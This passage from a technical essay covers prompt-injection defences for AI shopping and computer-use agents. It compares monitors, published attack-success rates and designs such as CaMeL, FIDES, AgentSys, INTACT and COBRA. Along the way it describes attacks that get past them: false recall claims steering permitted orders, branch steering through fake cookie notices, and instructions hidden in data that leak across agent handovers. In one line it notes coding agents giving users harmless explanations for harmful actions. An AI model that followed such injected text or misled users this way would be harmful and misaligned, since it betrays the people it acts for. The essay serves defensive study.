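A more specific request would help somewhat. If the user had set a price limit and the false claim led the agent to exceed it, a monitor could catch the order by checking it against the request, without any information about recalls. If the order stayed within the limit, the monitor would need some way to verify the claim or to restrict which decisions the agent can base on unverified text.

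The closest measured case to a plain lie on a seller's own page is AlignmentCheck's poor result on forged data. That result may not carry over exactly, because those attacks forged the source of the data.

### Developers' figures with and without safeguards

Monitors perform worse against attackers who adapt to them, so results on fixed attack sets overstate how well monitors work. Some developers therefore test their agents against adaptive attackers. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the attacker combines many known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment.

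The safeguards in that test were mainly content detectors. Anthropic scans all untrusted content for commands, including those in hidden text, images and deceptive parts of a page, and changes the model's behaviour when it finds one. The figures therefore measure how much a developer's whole defence helps and don't show how well any of the designs above would work.

Anthropic published the figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 from that model's system card and those for Opus 4.8 from a card published in May 2026.

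| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, share of attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The attacks on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 may have differed, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not show that Opus 4.8 is easier to manipulate. In the same set of results as Opus 4.8, the older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% without safeguards. Comparing each model with and without safeguards is more informative. Safeguards reduced the attack success rate by about 98% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for Opus 4.5.

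They helped much less in the test with 200 attempts, partly because small chances add up. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, since attacks may always fail in many environments and succeed repeatedly in a few. But even a low success rate per attempt can pose a serious risk if attackers can keep trying. Anthropic calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

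The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If safeguards were on, the improvement over Opus 4.8 is smaller than it seems, because Opus 4.8 also had a success rate of zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a vulnerability in about 2.3% of those situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the model's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

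According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of indirect ones on average. OpenAI split these results by attack route, so the gap cannot show whether subtle wording helped.

None of these figures separates subtle attacks from overt ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the attacks as malicious instructions, so the tests may not include false claims that contain no instruction. If they don't, an agent could believe every invented recall and still have an attack success rate close to zero.

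## Tracking sources and checking claims

The monitors described so far have to recognise manipulation in a text, an action or a model's internal state. Other defences limit what a text may influence based on its source. They treat a polite sentence and a blunt command on a seller's page the same way, so an attacker gains little by changing the wording.

How much these defences help depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. If the seller's page gets the agent to send the seller the user's contact list, that action is unauthorised, because the user asked only for a printer. But suppose the agent orders from the seller because it believes the false recall claim. The user did ask for an order from the best supplier, so this is a permitted action chosen for a false reason. Tracking sources can block nearly all actions of the first kind but may do nothing about the second.

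### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes an agent plan before it reads anything a stranger wrote. Based on the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it would handle the printer order roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program that fetches each supplier's page, extracts the price and features, and orders the cheapest suitable printer.
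2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each page as a labelled value that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and returns the details the program needs.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the inputs came from and whether a security policy allows the call. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who is not entitled to read it.

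If the page contains an instruction to send the contact list, the second model may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that does. The page can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, such as which supplier gets the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

Even without any security policies, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2% on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialised ones. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL makes it safer.

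All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants told the agent to email their details to a stranger. The coordinating agent's planner never received this instruction, but its program pasted a summary of the database into a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, and no attacks succeeded against the new version.

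### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as two implementations of a pattern that keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. But FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) plans one step at a time, so the agent can adjust its plan as it works.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. In the printer case, the user's request would be trusted and the shop pages untrusted. The agent would then work like this:

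1. A tool returns a shop page. Reading it would make the planning model's context untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.
3. The model can also open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
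4. Before a consequential action such as a payment, FIDES checks whether the decision to take it came from a trusted context. If not, it blocks the action.

Some tasks require the agent to react to what it finds. For these, Costa and colleagues suggest restricting the isolated model's answer to yes or no. A single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. (Their tests did not use this option.)

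On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. No attack succeeded against the ordinary agent either once Costa and colleagues gave it labels and policies. The security therefore comes from the labels and policies, while FIDES's variables let the agent do more work within the limits the policies set.

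These counts leave out several kinds of success that the benchmark had flagged, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions, so the zero doesn't mean that everything the agent wrote was accurate. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. They note that a stricter policy could require the message's content to be trusted too, but that would rule out summaries of outside emails.

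### AgentSys: isolating what tools return

An ordinary agent keeps everything its tools return in its context, so an injected instruction can take effect at any later step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on undefended agents. In four-step tasks, attacks that arrived at the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those that arrived at the third.

AgentSys gives each tool call to a separate worker agent. The worker reads the tool's output and returns only the values the main agent needs, in a fixed format that ordinary code checks. A worker reading a shop page might return a price, a delivery date and a stock level. The rest of the page never enters the main agent's context. Workers can start their own workers for further steps, and AgentSys checks any that try to change something rather than just read it.

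Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.25% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. With isolation but not the extra checks, the rate was 2.19%. The format leaves little room for an injected instruction, but a worker that has accepted a false statement can still return it as a valid value.

### INTACT: limiting what each page element can do

Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (October 2026) proposes INTACT, which uses rules that web browsers already enforce. In a browser, a link can open a page and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither. An ordinary agent loses these distinctions because it reads the page as one long text, so a paragraph can lead it to click a button elsewhere.

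INTACT first records which party created or changed each element of the page, such as a heading, link or text field. This is difficult because browsers treat anything that an outside company's script writes into a page as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements.

A language model then decides, one element at a time, whether the task requires clicking it, typing into it or selecting something. The model's input includes the user's request and a short log of earlier operations, but no text from other elements. INTACT carries out an operation only if that kind of element supports it, and it prompts the user before acting on any third-party element.

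Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real pages with added attacks and simulated an easily persuaded agent by telling the model to follow injected instructions. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all the attacks that got through asked the agent to use the attacker's own text field or button. Text that asked the agent to act on a different element almost never worked, because the model was not deciding about that element when it read the text.

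### A permitted order for a false reason

The false recall claim can get past all four systems. None of their tests used the printer case, so this follows from their designs.

CaMeL's program might include a step that drops any supplier with a recall. A false recall claim would then trigger a branch that the planning model wrote itself. If the program never checks for recalls, the false claim has no effect, but the program would also miss a real recall.

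With FIDES, the agent might have the isolated model answer yes or no to whether the rival has recalled its printers. That one-bit answer is too short to carry a command, but a yes could still lead the agent to rule out the rival. AgentSys has the same problem when a worker reports a recall in the correct format. INTACT assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it would treat a claim on the seller's own page as trusted content. It also cannot compare values across elements, so it is poorly suited to finding the cheapest printer.

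An open command can exploit the same weakness. Suppose CaMeL's second model reads all the shop pages together and picks the best supplier. A command on one page to pick that shop might work, and the purchase would still fit the program. For these systems, the wording of a manipulation matters less than whether the attacker's goal requires something outside the plan.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of attack branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans need many branches because the planner can't know what will appear. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

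*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) later tested branch steering on a new benchmark of 101 tasks, such as bank transfers and warehouse orders. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that planned in advance, so fixing the plan early made little difference to attacks that stayed within it.

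Labels could in principle show that an untrusted claim influenced the choice, but they can miss indirect influence. Suppose the program starts by marking every supplier as acceptable and changes the mark only if it finds a recall. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter may keep treating such a mark as trusted, although it depends on what the pages contain. Costa and colleagues accept a similar gap for confidential data because closing it would block too many useful actions.

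### Checking the claim itself

To stop the false recall claim, the agent needs information that the seller does not control. It could look for an independent source, consult a reference the user already trusts, or ask the user.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested a version of the last two. Their system, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, operations and values each branch of a plan may use. It accepts a critical value only from the user's request or from an approved source that can establish it. If neither provides the value, COBRA asks the user during planning, before any outside text can influence the question.

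For the email about a supplier's new bank account, this would mean accepting the account number from the company's own records but rejecting the same number from the email. COBRA doesn't depend on judging whether the email is honest, so it avoids the problem that honest and fraudulent emails can be identical. However, an honest supplier's new account also has to wait until someone confirms it.

None of the 33 attacks that tested this rule succeeded against the full system, but 55% succeeded with the rule switched off. Across the whole benchmark, COBRA raised four false alarms in 138 ordinary runs and kept 97% of the usefulness of the agent that planned in advance. These benchmark-wide figures reflect all of COBRA's protections, not just the checking of values.

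The test still provides little information about the recall claim, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's action broke the limits in force. An order from an approved shop at an acceptable price breaks no limits, even if the agent placed it because of a lie. Of the evaluations described here, COBRA's comes closest to testing a check on the claim itself, but it does not measure how well an agent can find out whether a recall is real.

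#### Independent sources

Zscaler's test gives some indication that comparison helps, since no model accepted the fake DeBank site when the agent also received the official one. But a second source is useful only if it does not share the first one's errors. For two sources A and B that make the same claim,

P(both false) = P(A false) × P(B false | A false).

If sources A and B are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If B copies A, both are wrong 10% of the time. A seller who plants the same recall story on three review sites therefore adds no evidence for it, but an agent that counts pages may treat them as three independent confirmations.

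Having two models read the same page doesn't solve this problem. Foerster and colleagues considered comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what the first saw. These checks can catch misreadings, but an attacker may control both what the screenshot shows and the code. Even when both models read a false recall notice correctly, their agreement only confirms that the notice is on the page.

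Nor do labels show that sources support each other. FIDES can label a value with everyone who might have written part of it. If the agent combines the seller's claim with the rival's own statement, the label becomes

{seller} ∪ {rival} = {seller, rival}.

A combined label shows that either company could have influenced the result, but not whether their statements agree. A useful check would compare the two statements while they still have separate labels. It could then require evidence beyond a competitor's claim before the agent excludes a supplier.

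A trusted reference, such as an official list of recalls, is simpler to use, but it may be out of date, so a missing entry doesn't rule out a very recent recall. The agent could then ask the rival, which also has a reason to lie, but a different one.

#### User confirmation

INTACT gives a rough measure of how often confirmation would interrupt people. Its plans would have triggered consent requests on 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks (about 10%). On 58 of these tasks, the request concerned a cookie or privacy dialog, and on another 22, the supposed third party was the site's own second domain.

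Attacks are probably much rarer in real use than in the test, so most of the requests users approve would be harmless. If one task in 1,000 involved such an attack, users would see about 800 harmless requests for every malicious one, and few would still read them carefully. Costa and colleagues warn that confirmation requests can cause fatigue and leave users open to social engineering.

Whether confirmation works also depends on what information the request includes. A user asked only to approve a $240 printer order has no reason to object. The user needs to know that the agent excluded a cheaper supplier because of a recall, and that only a competitor reported the recall. Confirmation can also fail if the agent has accepted forged data as real, as when coding agents gave users a harmless explanation for a harmful action.

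### The cost in useful work

The usual objection to strict limits is that they make agents much less useful. The measured losses vary widely.

| System | Test | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, industrial maintenance tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| CaMeL for computer use | OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | At most 57% of the performance of frontier models kept |
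| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of four task sets | Completion fell from 84% to 50% |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo and ASB | Completion rose from 63.5% to 64.4% |
| INTACT | 1,091 real web pages | Suitable plans fell from 59.3% to 56.2% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. CaMeL loses much more performance on AssetOpsBench, perhaps because those tasks more often need steps that the agent discovers only while working. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan too early.

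INTACT's figure is the least certain. It comes from a language model that judged the plans without results from running them and gave no clear verdict on about a third. The model's verdicts show INTACT clearly losing functionality on 3.7% of tasks. Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model calls in parallel would cut the 83 seconds to about 12.5.

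The designers mainly reply that better models lose less performance. CaMeL's average loss on AssetOpsBench was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. FIDES completed 68% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. AgentSys also suggests that isolation need not reduce performance much if the agent can still change its plan, and its designers argue that a shorter context helps the agent make decisions.

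Better models cannot remove the whole loss, however. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that in about 20 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Some of these tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended. That fairly describes the security policy, but a user who wanted the agent to pay a bill in the file still has to pay it themselves.

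Hiding untrusted text can also lead to poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted descriptions, and the agent judged one suspicious by its size alone. It completed the task, but it might also have changed the password because of a large legitimate payment.

Comparison shopping depends even more on untrusted text, because sellers write most of the relevant information. A practical policy lets sellers' text influence the choice within limits the user sets, since ignoring that text entirely would make the task impossible. For example, if the best honest offer for a printer is $200 and the user's limit is $250, a false claim can make the user overpay by at most $50, as long as every approved printer is good enough.

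The agent could then save its checks for claims that change the decision. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if it reliably exposes false claims and

pL > c.

If p = 10% and L = $40 (invented figures), a check is worth making if it costs less than $4 in time and delay. Most statements on a shop page would not change the order even if they were false, so the agent could ignore them and look up only the recall.
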